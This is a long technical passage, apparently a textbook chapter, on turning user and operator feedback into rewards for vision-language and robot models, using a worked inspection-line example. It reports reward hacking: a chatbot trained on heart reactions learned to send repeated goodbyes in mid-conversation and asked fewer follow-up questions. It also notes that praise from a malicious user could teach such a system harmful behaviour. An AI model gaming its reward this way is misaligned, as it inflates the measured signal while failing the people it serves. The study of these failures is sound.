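Misra and colleagues tested imitation and pairs on text-only writing tasks with simulated users. Some users fixed everything they disliked, while others fixed only part. The researchers measured how much a thorough user still had to edit, as a fraction of the answer's length. On summaries, imitating thorough corrections reduced this from 0.95 to 0.54, but imitating partial ones barely helped (0.93). Pairs did better than imitation with partial corrections (0.83), but with thorough ones they did worse than no training (1.08). Combining the two methods gave 0.21 and 0.36. On emails, pairs beat imitation with both kinds of user, and the combination didn't beat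 pairs. An operator with 500 flags to mark will usually fix the wrong word and leave the rest, which favors using pairs, alone or in combination.

Pairs can mislead a reward model when a person writes one side and a model writes the other. Li and colleagues trained a reward model to score human captions above a model's captions of the same images. It did worse than chance on a standard test and consistently chose captions with more hallucinations, because it had learned differences in length and style. Creating the pair by changing one word of the model's own sentence avoids most of this problem.

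Users' replies and operators' takeovers can also supply rewards, but they need methods of their own.

### Credit for the faulty phrase or region

Seven of the eight words in the corrected sentence were fine. The simplest way to target the error is to give the word "missing" a reward of −1 and the other words 0. The policy-gradient update then lowers the probability of "missing" in that position and doesn't affect the mention of the scratch, except through side effects of the shared weights.

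*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) took a similar approach with pairs. Annotators corrected about 1,400 image descriptions, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. The most common errors concerned objects (41%), positions (20%) and numbers (17%). The method builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but an answer's score is the change in its log probability since training began.

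Ordinary DPO counts every token equally. Yu and colleagues gave changed tokens five times the weight of unchanged ones:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{unchanged}} \log p_i + 5\sum_{\text{changed}} \log p_i\Big]$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, and $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus five times the number of changed ones. If each word is one token, "missing" now accounts for 5/12 (42%) of the sentence's score instead of 1/8 (12.5%).

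Human checkers found hallucinations in 109 of the original model's 146 test answers and in 81 of the trained model's. The share of answers with hallucinated objects fell by 34.8%. Further training on ordinary visual questions, without the corrections, reduced the count from 109 to 95. Ordinary DPO on the corrections brought it to 84, and the extra weight removed only three more. The corrections themselves seem to have been more valuable than the extra weight, since 200 of them worked about as well as roughly ten times as many whole-answer rankings.

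More recent work automates the search for faulty phrases. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, trained a model called Perceval to check each claim in an answer against the image and list the false phrases. They combined it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates several answers to one question and computes each answer's advantage $A$ from how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. Every token normally gets the same advantage. Min and colleagues reduced it for tokens in the false phrases:

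$$A' = A - \alpha\,|A|$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a false phrase gets 0.9 in an answer with an advantage of +1, and −1.1 in an answer with an advantage of −1. A false phrase in a good answer therefore still gets a positive reward, though a smaller one. If all the answers in a group receive the same reward, $A$ is zero and the phrase gets no penalty.

On a visual-search test with 191 images, this raised the accuracy of a model with 3 billion weights from 80.1% to 83.2%, or six more images answered correctly. With $\alpha = 0.3$, accuracy fell to 78.5%, below ordinary GRPO. Min and colleagues think the stronger penalty fell too heavily on harmless words inside the false phrases, such as articles and prepositions. The experiment used no operator feedback, because the main reward came from automatically checked answers and another AI model had labeled Perceval's training data. But an operator who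 marks which words in an answer are wrong supplies the same kind of information as Perceval.

The model's outline of an image region can have its own reward. This reward can be the area where the model's outline and the operator's corrected outline overlap, divided by the total area they cover. If the operator drags a 40-by-40-pixel outline 20 pixels to the right, the overlap is 800 pixels out of 2,400, and the reward is 0.33. If the operator leaves the outline in place, the reward is 1. In a model that writes coordinates as text, this reward applies to the coordinate tokens, and the flag's reward applies to the word "defect".

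### Reward models for images in 2025 and 2026

Many reward models give each answer a single number. Generative reward models also write out reasons for the score, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains. A person can then check why an answer scored badly. The reward model in *Learning What Matters* (2026) selects the aspects of an answer that matter for the question, scores them separately and combines the scores.

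Models were only modestly accurate as judges at the start of this period. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 expert-labeled comparisons of answers to prompts, including prompts about images. The best general models of the time agreed with the experts on 72% of them, compared with 50% for guessing. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that vision-language models are still far worse at judging robot performance than at judging images or text.

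Li and colleagues showed that scoring well on such tests doesn't require human preferences. They took captions from the web and changed one fact in each, such as making a red fence blue. They then trained a small scoring layer on top of an unchanged vision-language model to prefer the original captions. Their largest version beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on one benchmark.

The same study gives a good reason not to choose a reward model by its benchmark score. Two scoring layers trained on different halves of the altered captions scored about the same on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations. Li and colleagues then retrained the layer on the policy's own captions, labeled by automatic checkers. Using the retrained layer to choose among candidate captions cut a standard measure of hallucination by 5.1 points, even though that layer scored lower on every reward benchmark.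 A plant already collects examples of its own model's mistakes, so it should train and test its reward model on them.

### When to train a reward model

The inspection line doesn't need a reward model for the flags its operator has judged, because each mark determines the score for both possible answers. Using the mark directly avoids adding a reward model's errors to the operator's.

Written descriptions are different because GRPO might generate eight for one part, and the operator has judged only the one that appeared on the screen. A reward model can score the others. It can also average out random mistakes across similar cases and estimate a new checkpoint's quality before anyone uses it. But it can't add information that the marks don't contain. If it were trained only on flagged parts, its scores for the 9,500 parts that the vision-language model passed would be guesses.

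For open-ended text, Asghari and colleagues found that updating a policy without a reward model wasn't competitive with updating the policy and a reward model together. Their best method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the results of a conventional method that used 200,000. Part of that gain came from choosing which answers to compare. Another AI model judged the answers in place of a human.

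### How a reward model goes stale

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from, but training the policy changes its answers. Suppose January's checkpoint often mistakes reflections for scratches, and the reward model learns to penalize that. By March the policy has stopped flagging reflections and started flagging dust. The reward model was not trained on any judgements about dust, so it may score those flags highly. Further training would then produce more of them, raising the measured reward while real quality stalls or falls.

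Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to keep a text-only reward model current without new labels. They retrained it on the old comparisons but gave more weight to answers that the new policy was likely to produce. For a single judged answer $y$ to input $x$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

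and for a comparison it is the product of the two answers' weights. The denominator is the logged probability. If the model flagged a part at 0.70 and the new checkpoint would flag it at 0.35, the old mark counts half.

With a small language model that writes summaries, the method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model in place of people. The reweighting probably accounts for only part of the gain, because the researchers also changed the drift penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, standard training won 59.6% of the time, the new penalty alone 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%. Raw weights also vary so much for long answers that the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a billion into 1.02.

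Ackermann and colleagues avoided new labels because they are expensive to collect. A deployed model gets new labels every day, so the better remedy for a plant is to keep retraining the reward model on recent ones. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a general move from fixed reward models towards updating the reward and the policy together. The order of updating and scoring also matters. At each step, the method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) updates its scoring model on human-labeled examples before using it to score the rest.

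Engineers can look for signs of staleness between updates. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores and looking for answers that earn unusually high rewards but do poorly on independent checks. It also recommends versioning the whole reward specification, including its thresholds and rules. On the inspection line, changing the value of a wrong flag from −1 to −0.25 creates a new version of the reward. The plant should keep the operator's original marks in the log so that it can recompute the rewards.

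### A chatbot trained on heart emojis

Han and colleagues put a reward model trained on users' reactions into production at Meta. Their system was a text-only chatbot, but it is one of the clearest public examples of the full process of turning a button press into a reward.

The first step was to choose a signal that was common enough to collect at scale, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. Users could press and hold a response to add a heart, called a "love" reaction. Users whose share of first-day responses with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, after controlling for several other differences between users. The same difference in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, so they don't show that earning more hearts would make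 people stay.

Only about one response in a thousand received a heart. Han and colleagues built a training set of a million responses and raised the share with hearts to 10%. They labeled every response without a heart 0, whether the user disliked the answer or just closed the app. The reward model, which had 8 billion weights, learned to predict the chance of a heart from the response and up to ten earlier turns of conversation.

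Given one response that had received a heart and one that hadn't, the reward model scored the first higher 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta hadn't trained directly for hearts, the model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often live users gave hearts. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also tended to give justified refusals low scores, since users rarely give them hearts.

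Han and colleagues therefore combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot, each with a different weight on hearts, and tested each version live on at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Weights on helpfulness and safety | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
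| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The rate of heart reactions rose from about 1,000 per million responses to 1,097 and 1,280. The moderate version's gain is only just statistically significant. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the clearest change was a more cheerful tone.

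The reward model had also learned that people often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. Both versions trained for hearts produced about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the aggressive version sometimes generated goodbyes turn after turn when the user hadn't finished. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the task better.

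The high correlation across earlier versions did not predict this, because none of those versions had been trained to raise the score. Han and colleagues controlled the problem by trying several weights, and judged the moderate version a healthy balance. For future work, they suggest counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is already high. A goodbye could then earn a reward at the natural end of a conversation but not in the middle of one.

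## Updating the model from its logged answers

At the end of a day, the inspection line's log holds 500 judged answers, which the training program uses to update the model's weights. Developers mostly choose among four update rules, which differ in how they treat answers marked wrong and in whether they need more than one judged answer per photograph.

### Imitating the answers marked right

The simplest rule is filtered fine-tuning, which discards every answer marked wrong and trains the model to reproduce the rest as if a person had written them. This is the policy gradient with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. It's stable and doesn't need logged probabilities.

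Training only on the answers marked right would teach the line's model to say "defect" every time, because all 160 of those answers say "defect". The plant can instead relabel the 340 false alarms as "no defect" and train on all 500 photographs with correct answers. If each confirmed defect counts four times as much as each false alarm, a well-trained model will give "defect" a probability above one half when the real chance of a defect is above 20%. A wrong-flag reward of −0.25 gives the same threshold.

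The plant can't relabel written descriptions this way, so there filtered fine-tuning has to rely on the ones marked right.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested a nightly version of this rule for up to a year. Text-only models with 0.6 billion weights attempted 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated store, and each night they trained on the attempts a judge had accepted. With the store's own score as the judge, the average test result rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week. One model that continued for a year stayed between 55 and 64 after the second week. Nearly all the improvement came from learning to complete a purchase at all, and the models hardly got better at choosing products.

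Other runs used a separate model to judge attempts from the simulated users' reactions. In seven of 20 such runs, the model trained on a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or less. The judge usually accepted the failed attempt because a polite user had thanked the model for trying and left. A model had at most six accepted attempts to learn from on its first night, so one bad example had a large effect. A single error would matter much less on an inspection line with 160 right marks a day.

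Mostly correct examples didn't always prevent a decline either. Four models had only about two accepted attempts a day to train on, at least 90% of them correct. Their scores fell from 53–60 after two weeks to 9–22 after 60 days. Kongsilp couldn't explain the decline. In the runs where attempts were judged from reactions, the models also trained on pairs of failed and successful attempts, so those runs don't test imitation alone.

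### Weighting by the logged probability

The policy gradient can learn from wrong answers too, but it needs an average over the current model's answers, and the log holds an older checkpoint's. The standard correction multiplies each update by the ratio that Ackermann and colleagues used for reward models, the answer's present probability divided by its logged probability. The old checkpoint gave answer $y$ with probability $\pi_{\text{log}}$ and the current model gives it probability $\pi_\theta$, so the average update over the log becomes

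$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{log}} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{log}}} \, r \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \sum_y \pi_\theta \, r \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta,$$

which is the on-policy gradient. Suppose the old checkpoint gave an answer with probability 0.10 and the current model would give it with probability 0.60. The answer then counts six times, because the log contains too few like it. A handful of large ratios can dominate a batch, so developers often cap them.

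The ratio matters most for wrong answers. Training lowers their log-probability, which has no lower limit. Reducing an answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.005 improves the objective as much as reducing it from 0.5 to 0.05, so an old mistake keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped making it. This rarely happens with on-policy data, because a model seldom produces answers that it gives a tiny probability.

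In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on text-only mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, giving +1 for each correct solution and −1 for each incorrect one. Without the importance ratio, the model improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its solutions were malformed.

Their own rule gives right answers full weight and multiplies the weight of wrong ones by the ratio, capped at 1. It doesn't apply the ratio to right answers because that would slow learning on the right answers the model rarely gives, which are the ones it most needs to learn.

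| Rule | Weight on a right answer | Weight on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning | 1 | 0 |
| Policy gradient without correction | 1 | 1 |
| Policy gradient with full correction | ratio | ratio |
| Suhr and Artzi | ratio, at most 1 | ratio, at most 1 |
| Le Roux and colleagues | 1 | ratio, at most 1 |

Using wrong answers this way gave higher accuracy than discarding them. Results were best when right answers carried about 10–20% of the total weight, whatever their actual share of the data. That balance may not suit an inspection line, because the relative weights also determine how readily the model flags a part.

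Ratios are harder to use with long answers because an answer's ratio is the product of the ratios for its words. If every word has become 10% less likely, an eight-word description has a ratio of 0.43 and a 64-word description has one of about 0.001. A common shortcut weights each word by its own ratio alone. According to *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), the exact correction for a word multiplies the ratios of all the words up to and including it, and the shortcut becomes less reliable as the model drifts from the one that produced the data. Frequent retraining keeps the ratios near 1, which is one reason for Composer's five-hour cycle.

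Another method, from *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), drops the importance ratio and updates only on answers whose average log-probability per token is at or below a threshold. A plant wouldn't need to log probabilities to use it, but the method generates new answers for every batch. Its filter also keeps very unlikely answers marked wrong, which can cause a collapse when they come from an old log.

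### An early deployment with live feedback

Suhr and Artzi used the capped ratio in their card game, where the follower's accuracy rose by 15.4 percentage points. Players could press a button at any moment, so the software had to match each press to an action. It subtracted 0.2 seconds from the time of each press to account for reaction time, added up the positive and negative presses between one action and the next, and used the sign of the total as the reward.

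The software then gave each action without a reward the reward of the next action that had one, if that action came within eight steps. This raised the share of actions with a reward from 63.1% to 82.2% without raising the error rate.

Suhr and Artzi treated each action as a contextual bandit problem, in which the model is given a situation, makes one choice and immediately receives a reward. This ignores an action's later consequences, which methods for longer robot tasks often account for using a value function (an estimate of future reward). But it makes the update simple enough for the model to learn from a few thousand games.

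A second experiment compared several designs over five rounds of 200 games each. In round four, the version that learned from both positive and negative presses reached 81.0% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for a version that ignored negative presses. Copying rewards backwards sped up learning slightly, but the version without this step soon caught up. Another version started with about a quarter of the human demonstrations and improved from 34.8% to 64.2%, though players rated only 2% of its first-round games positively. Operators at a plant that starts with a weak model would have to tolerate similarly poor performance at first.

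### KTO and single good or bad labels

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also learns from right and wrong answers, but it compares the model with its own starting point instead of using logged probabilities. The name refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built that idea into a loss, which is a number that training tries to reduce:

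$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))] & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U\,[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))] & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases}$$

In this formula, $r = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the change in the answer's log-probability relative to the starting model, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the model has drifted in general. The training program computes it by pairing each input with an answer to a different input and averaging $r$ over these pairs, replacing a negative average with zero. Training then pushes $r$ above $z_0$ for good answers and below it for bad ones. The constant $\beta$ controls how soon this push weakens as $r$ moves away from $z_0$, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights on good and bad answers.

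Answers far from the reference point have little influence. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a reference point of zero, an answer marked good that has become 400 times less likely than it was at the start has about 18% of the influence of an unchanged one. This helps if the operator pressed the wrong button. But the answer could also have correctly flagged a rare hairline crack, and Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO may ignore difficult examples that the model needs.

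They recommend weights that make the good answers together count 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. With 160 right flags and 340 wrong ones, each right flag would count 2.1 to 3.2 times as much as a wrong one. If missed defects cost a plant four times as much as false alarms, each right flag should count about four times as much. The recommended range comes from language benchmarks, so the plant's own costs are a better guide.

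On text-only models with 1 to 30 billion weights, KTO matched or beat DPO, which trains directly on pairs of answers. In one test, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one answer per prompt, as in a deployment log. With 72% less training data, the KTO model won 63% of comparisons with reference answers, compared with 60% for DPO trained on the full pairs. The difference is within the margin of error, but matching DPO with so much less data is still a good result. All the experiments used fixed datasets, and the researchers left repeated training on a model's new answers to future work.

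### Why GRPO needs several answers to one question

GRPO, the rule that Min and colleagues combined with Perceval, first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It divides an answer's distance from its group's average reward by the spread of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \varepsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $A_i$ is its advantage and std is the standard deviation of the rewards, a measure of their spread. Suppose four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only the first answer earns 1, its advantage is +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so a success gets a larger advantage when it is rarer.

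If all four rewards are equal, each reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes the small constant $\varepsilon$ in its description of GRPO, which prevents division by zero. All four advantages are then 0, so the model learns nothing from the group, whether the answers were all correct or all wrong.

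In a raw deployment log, each photograph has only one judged answer, so each group has one member, whose reward always equals the group's mean. All 500 of the inspection line's marks would therefore produce advantages of zero. Grouping different photographs together would give nonzero advantages, but these would partly reflect which parts are easy to judge.

Lambert says developers usually run GRPO with many more answers per prompt than with other methods, because the advantage depends entirely on comparing answers within the group. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiment, a reward model scored 64 answers per question, and accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 82.9% to 88.2%.

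A plant could fill the gap in the same way for its written descriptions:

1. Train a reward model on the operators' marks and corrections.
2. Take photographs from the log and have the current checkpoint write, say, eight new descriptions of each.
3. Score the descriptions with the reward model and calculate their advantages.
4. Update the policy, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version.
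5. Retrain the reward model as new marks arrive.

For the last step, *DeepSeekMath* describes mixing 10% of older data into the reward model's training. GRPO doesn't need the old logged probabilities because the current model generates the new descriptions. Its probability ratio only corrects for changes to the model since it generated each group of descriptions.

GRPO is still a poor choice for the flags, even though they don't need a reward model. If the model gives "defect" a probability of 0.70, about 25% of groups of four will contain four identical answers. At 0.98, about 92% will. A false alarm the model is almost certain about would therefore rarely lead to an update, although it is the kind of mistake the plant wants to correct. Training on relabeled photographs avoids this problem.

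### RESPECT and the tangram game

RESPECT is the closest to a direct test of these rules on a deployed vision-language model. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) had the model play a game with people and learn from what they typed next.

The person and the model see the same ten tangrams (abstract figures made from simple geometric shapes) in different orders. Only the person knows which three to five are the targets. The person types an instruction such as "select the butterfly", and the model responds with a command that selects or deselects images. The game succeeds if the model selects all the targets and nothing else within ten turns. The game is hard because the same figure can look like a bat to one person and a lowercase "w" to another.

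The model was IDEFICS2-8B, an open vision-language model with 8 billion weights. Chen and colleagues first trained it on 90 successful turns from games between two people. They trained it with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed.

#### Reading feedback in the next message

After each round of games, a feedback decoder read the transcripts and classified the player's reply to each move, so the players never had to rate anything. The decoder was the original IDEFICS2-8B with a text-only prompt, which explained that corrections and words like "undo" usually mean negative feedback, and that "good" or moving on to the next target usually means positive feedback. One version classified replies as positive or negative, and another added a neutral class.

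The method depends on feedback being easier to understand than the task. A model that can't find a butterfly can still recognize "no, try again" as a complaint. People also found the feedback easier to judge, as three annotators who reviewed the same turns agreed 93% of the time on whether the player was satisfied, but only 65% of the time on what the model should have done.

If neutral replies count as positive, the decoder was wrong less than 10% of the time when it labeled a reply positive. It more often mislabeled positive feedback as negative, which happened in about 15% of all its decisions. The last move of each game had no reply, so Chen and colleagues left it out.

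#### The update

Positive feedback earned a reward of 1, neutral feedback 0 and negative feedback −0.1. For the policy-gradient versions, the update for one move $a$ in context $x$ was

$$c \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log P(a \mid x;\theta), \qquad c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R \ge 0 \\ P(a \mid x;\theta)/p & \text{if } R < 0 \end{cases}$$

where $R$ is the reward and $p$ is the logged probability. This is the rule that Le Roux and colleagues later used, without the cap of 1.

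Suppose the model selected the wrong tangram with a logged probability of 0.2, and further training has already reduced that to 0.05. The ratio is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, so the update has a strength of 0.25 × (−0.1) = −0.025. A positive example would have a strength of 1, which is 40 times as large in magnitude. If the probability falls to 0.01, the strength becomes −0.005. The penalty therefore shrinks toward zero as the model becomes less likely to repeat the mistake.

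#### Results

Chen and colleagues made six systems by pairing each of the two decoders with each of three training methods (filtered fine-tuning, policy gradient and KTO). All six ran at the same time, and each played about 330 games per round with randomly assigned players. The table gives the percentage of games that succeeded.

| Training rule and decoder | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
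|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning, two labels | 31.4 | 55.1 | 66.9 | 78.7 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, three labels | 31.4 | 55.8 | 67.8 | 74.0 |
| Policy gradient, two labels | 31.4 | 50.0 | 64.4 | 70.7 |
| Policy gradient, three labels | 31.4 | 56.8 | 62.4 | 70.3 |
| KTO, two labels | 31.4 | 45.1 | 52.0 | 46.9 |
| KTO, three labels | 31.4 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 66.1 |

The best system continued for three more rounds. Its success rate stayed at 77% in rounds four and five, then reached 82% in round six. In total, the study used 7,230 games over four weeks and cost $11,180. Chen and colleagues brought back the first model during the final round, and it succeeded in 33% of games, compared with 31% originally, so players getting better at the game explains almost none of the improvement.

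The success rate overstates how accurate the model's individual moves were, because players could correct its mistakes and carry on. The share of moves that exactly matched an annotator's choice rose from 31% to 52%. The share was 79% for human listeners, and pairs of people won all 50 of their games.

Chen and colleagues suspected that the plateau might have occurred because the adapters were too small to keep learning. Adding adapters to the part of the model that processes images helped a little in rounds four and five, but progress still slowed. They think the remaining gap to human players comes partly from the training rule, which doesn't trace a late failure back to earlier turns.

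#### Why imitation did best

Systems that learned only from positive feedback performed better. Each figure is based on about 330 games, so the eight-point lead over policy gradient with two labels is probably real, while the four-point lead with three labels could be chance. Chen and colleagues say this is because a negative reward rules out one of a great many possible selections without indicating a better one.

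That explanation fits the card game, where the follower had only five possible actions and negative feedback helped. But it doesn't fully account for the results, because Le Roux and colleagues also gained from wrong answers, and a mathematics problem has vastly more possible solutions than a tangram game has selections. Their rewards came from an automatic checker, while many of RESPECT's negative labels were mistaken. The accuracy of the negative labels probably matters at least as much as the number of possible answers.

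KTO performed worst. By round two, its two-label version had started producing meaningless commands such as "Deselect select". For round three, the researchers changed the weights on good and bad examples and blocked invalid commands, but performance stayed low. They suspect that KTO doesn't work well with repeated fine-tuning. The comparison wasn't quite fair to KTO, because its systems continued from their previous checkpoint each round while the others trained from scratch on all the data. The three-label version kept improving, and more tuning might have fixed the two-label version.

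#### What might not carry over

RESPECT trained the model on one game. Chen and colleagues expect that the model gained no wider ability and probably lost some of its other skills, but they didn't measure this. They also warn that a malicious user could teach such a system harmful behavior by praising it.

The players knew which tangrams were the targets, so they could tell whether the model was right. A technician who asks what a warning light means doesn't know the answer, and may thank the model for a wrong one. Kongsilp found this problem in a text-only customer-service test, where simulated customers couldn't see whether the model had completed their request. Of the conversations accepted as successes, 80% were failures, and most of these were accepted because the customers had sincerely thanked the model.

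Larger studies of feedback in conversation haven't repeatedly retrained and redeployed a model as RESPECT did. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports gains from training on a fixed dataset of real users' conversations, and lists continually updating the model as a next step.

### Choosing a rule for a given log

| What the log contains | Suitable rule | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
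| Two possible answers, with a mark on one of them | Supervised training on the right answer | Weight the examples by the cost of each kind of error |
| Open-ended answers with reliable "right" marks | Filtered fine-tuning | A few bad answers can do serious damage if good ones are scarce |
| Reliable "right" and "wrong" marks, with logged probabilities | Policy gradient with the ratio on wrong answers | Ratios become extreme for long answers |
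| Good and bad labels without logged probabilities | KTO | Test it carefully before repeating it every round |
| Enough marks to train a good reward model | GRPO on new answers to logged photographs | The reward model's errors affect every score |

The plant should train the inspection model on the corrected labels for its flags and start with filtered fine-tuning for its descriptions. It should still record the model's output probabilities from the first day, because they take up almost no space and the plant would need them to test later whether training on the descriptions marked wrong improves the model.

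## Learning from an operator who takes over

An inspector marks a flag after the model has given its answer, but someone supervising a robot often has to act sooner, for example when a part is slipping out of the gripper. The operator takes over by remote control, fixes the problem and hands control back. The recording shows that the robot was going wrong, roughly when, and what the operator did instead, but not which earlier movement caused the problem or whether the robot would have recovered by itself.

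### Copying the correction

The simplest way to use an intervention is to imitate it. HG-DAgger (human-gated dataset aggregation) trains the model on the operator's movements and ignores the rest of the recording. Intervention-weighted regression imitates the whole recording but gives the operator's part more weight. If the operator controls 5% of the steps, each of those steps counts 19 times as much as one of the robot's, so the two groups have equal total weight.

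Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deployable Vision-driven UAV River Navigation via Human-in-the-loop Preference Alignment* that imitation ignores a useful comparison. At a takeover, the log can hold two actions for the same situation, the one the robot proposed and the one the person chose. They applied the Bradley-Terry formula to this pair, using each action's log-probability as its score. Suppose a drone's policy gives "forward" a probability of 0.6 and "turn left" 0.2, and the operator turns left. The formula gives the operator's choice a probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 25%, so the update favors turning left with a strength of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. They also trained a reward estimator on the same pairs and used it to improve steps where nobody intervened. After five simulated flights along a river, combining the preference update with the reward estimator earned a higher final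 reward than the imitation methods or either one alone.

That drone had a small policy that chose among a few fixed movements. Many vision-language-action models instead use flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into a short sequence of joint movements, called an action chunk. The probability of the finished chunk is hard to compute, so the pair method and the logged-probability corrections that work for text are both hard to apply.

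Imitation also makes it hard for a robot to do better than the people it copies, so to surpass them it has to learn from its own attempts as well. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of fleets of up to 96 robots, six people performed five tasks by remote control and succeeded in about 81% of attempts on average, while the robots eventually reached 97% by practicing.

### RECAP, step by step

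RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies) learns from whole episodes, meaning complete attempts at a task, including the failed ones. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), at the company Physical Intelligence, introduced it in *π∗0.6*, which takes its title from the vision-language-action model they trained. After initial training on demonstrations, one round works like this:

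1. The robots attempt the task. An expert watches some of the attempts and takes over when necessary.
2. People label each episode a success or a failure.
3. Software turns the label into rewards. Every time step costs 1, except that the last step costs nothing after a success and carries a large penalty after a failure.
4. A second model, the value function, learns to predict the total reward still to come from the camera images and the instruction.
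5. Software uses these predictions to compute each action's advantage, and labels the action positive if the advantage exceeds a threshold. It labels all the operator's actions positive.
6. The vision-language-action model learns to imitate every recorded action, good or bad, with the label as an extra line of text in its input.

In use, the robot's input always includes the line "Advantage: positive", which makes the robot more likely to choose the kind of action that received that label.

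For a successful episode, the remaining reward is minus the number of steps left. Amin and colleagues scale it by the task's maximum length, so values run from −1 to 0. The value function divides this range into 201 bins and gives each one a probability, much as a language model does with tokens. Training raises the probability of the bin that contains the actual result, and the probability-weighted average of the bins is the value $V$. If the bins are evenly spaced and the task's limit is 200 seconds, neighboring bins are one second apart.

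The advantage compares two of these predictions:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, and $N$ is 50 steps, or one second at 50 commands per second. An action has a positive advantage if, one second later, the robot is doing better than the value function predicted.

### A worked episode

Suppose a robot arm at the end of the invented inspection line must put each flagged part in a tray within 10 seconds. The penalty is then 0.10 per second. The table lists one advantage for each second, with a threshold of zero.

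| Second | What happens | Value before | Value after | Advantage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot reaches for the part | −0.60 | −0.48 | +0.02 | positive |
| 2 | Robot grips it by the edge | −0.48 | −0.70 | −0.32 | negative |
| 3 | Robot lifts it and it starts to slip | −0.70 | −0.90 | −0.30 | negative |
| 4 | Operator takes over and grips it by the center | −0.90 | −0.40 | +0.40 | positive |
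| 5 | Operator hesitates before handing back | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.10 | positive |
| 6 | Robot carries it to the tray | −0.40 | −0.25 | +0.05 | positive |
| 7 | Robot swings too wide | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.05 | negative |
| 8 | Robot releases it into the tray | −0.20 | 0 | +0.10 | positive |

In the second row, the time penalty is 0.10 and the estimated value falls by 0.22, so the advantage is −0.32. The advantages add up to −0.20 because the attempt took eight seconds, while the value function had predicted six.

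RECAP labels the bad grip negative even though the episode ended in success. It also labels the operator's hesitation positive, because it treats every correction as good. The 2026 conference version of *π∗0.6* acknowledges that operators don't always act optimally and that taking over can disrupt the task. Amin and colleagues use corrections to fix large mistakes and supply movements the robot wouldn't have tried, and rely on the robot's own attempts for the finer details.

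Adding the label changes the policy through Bayes' rule:

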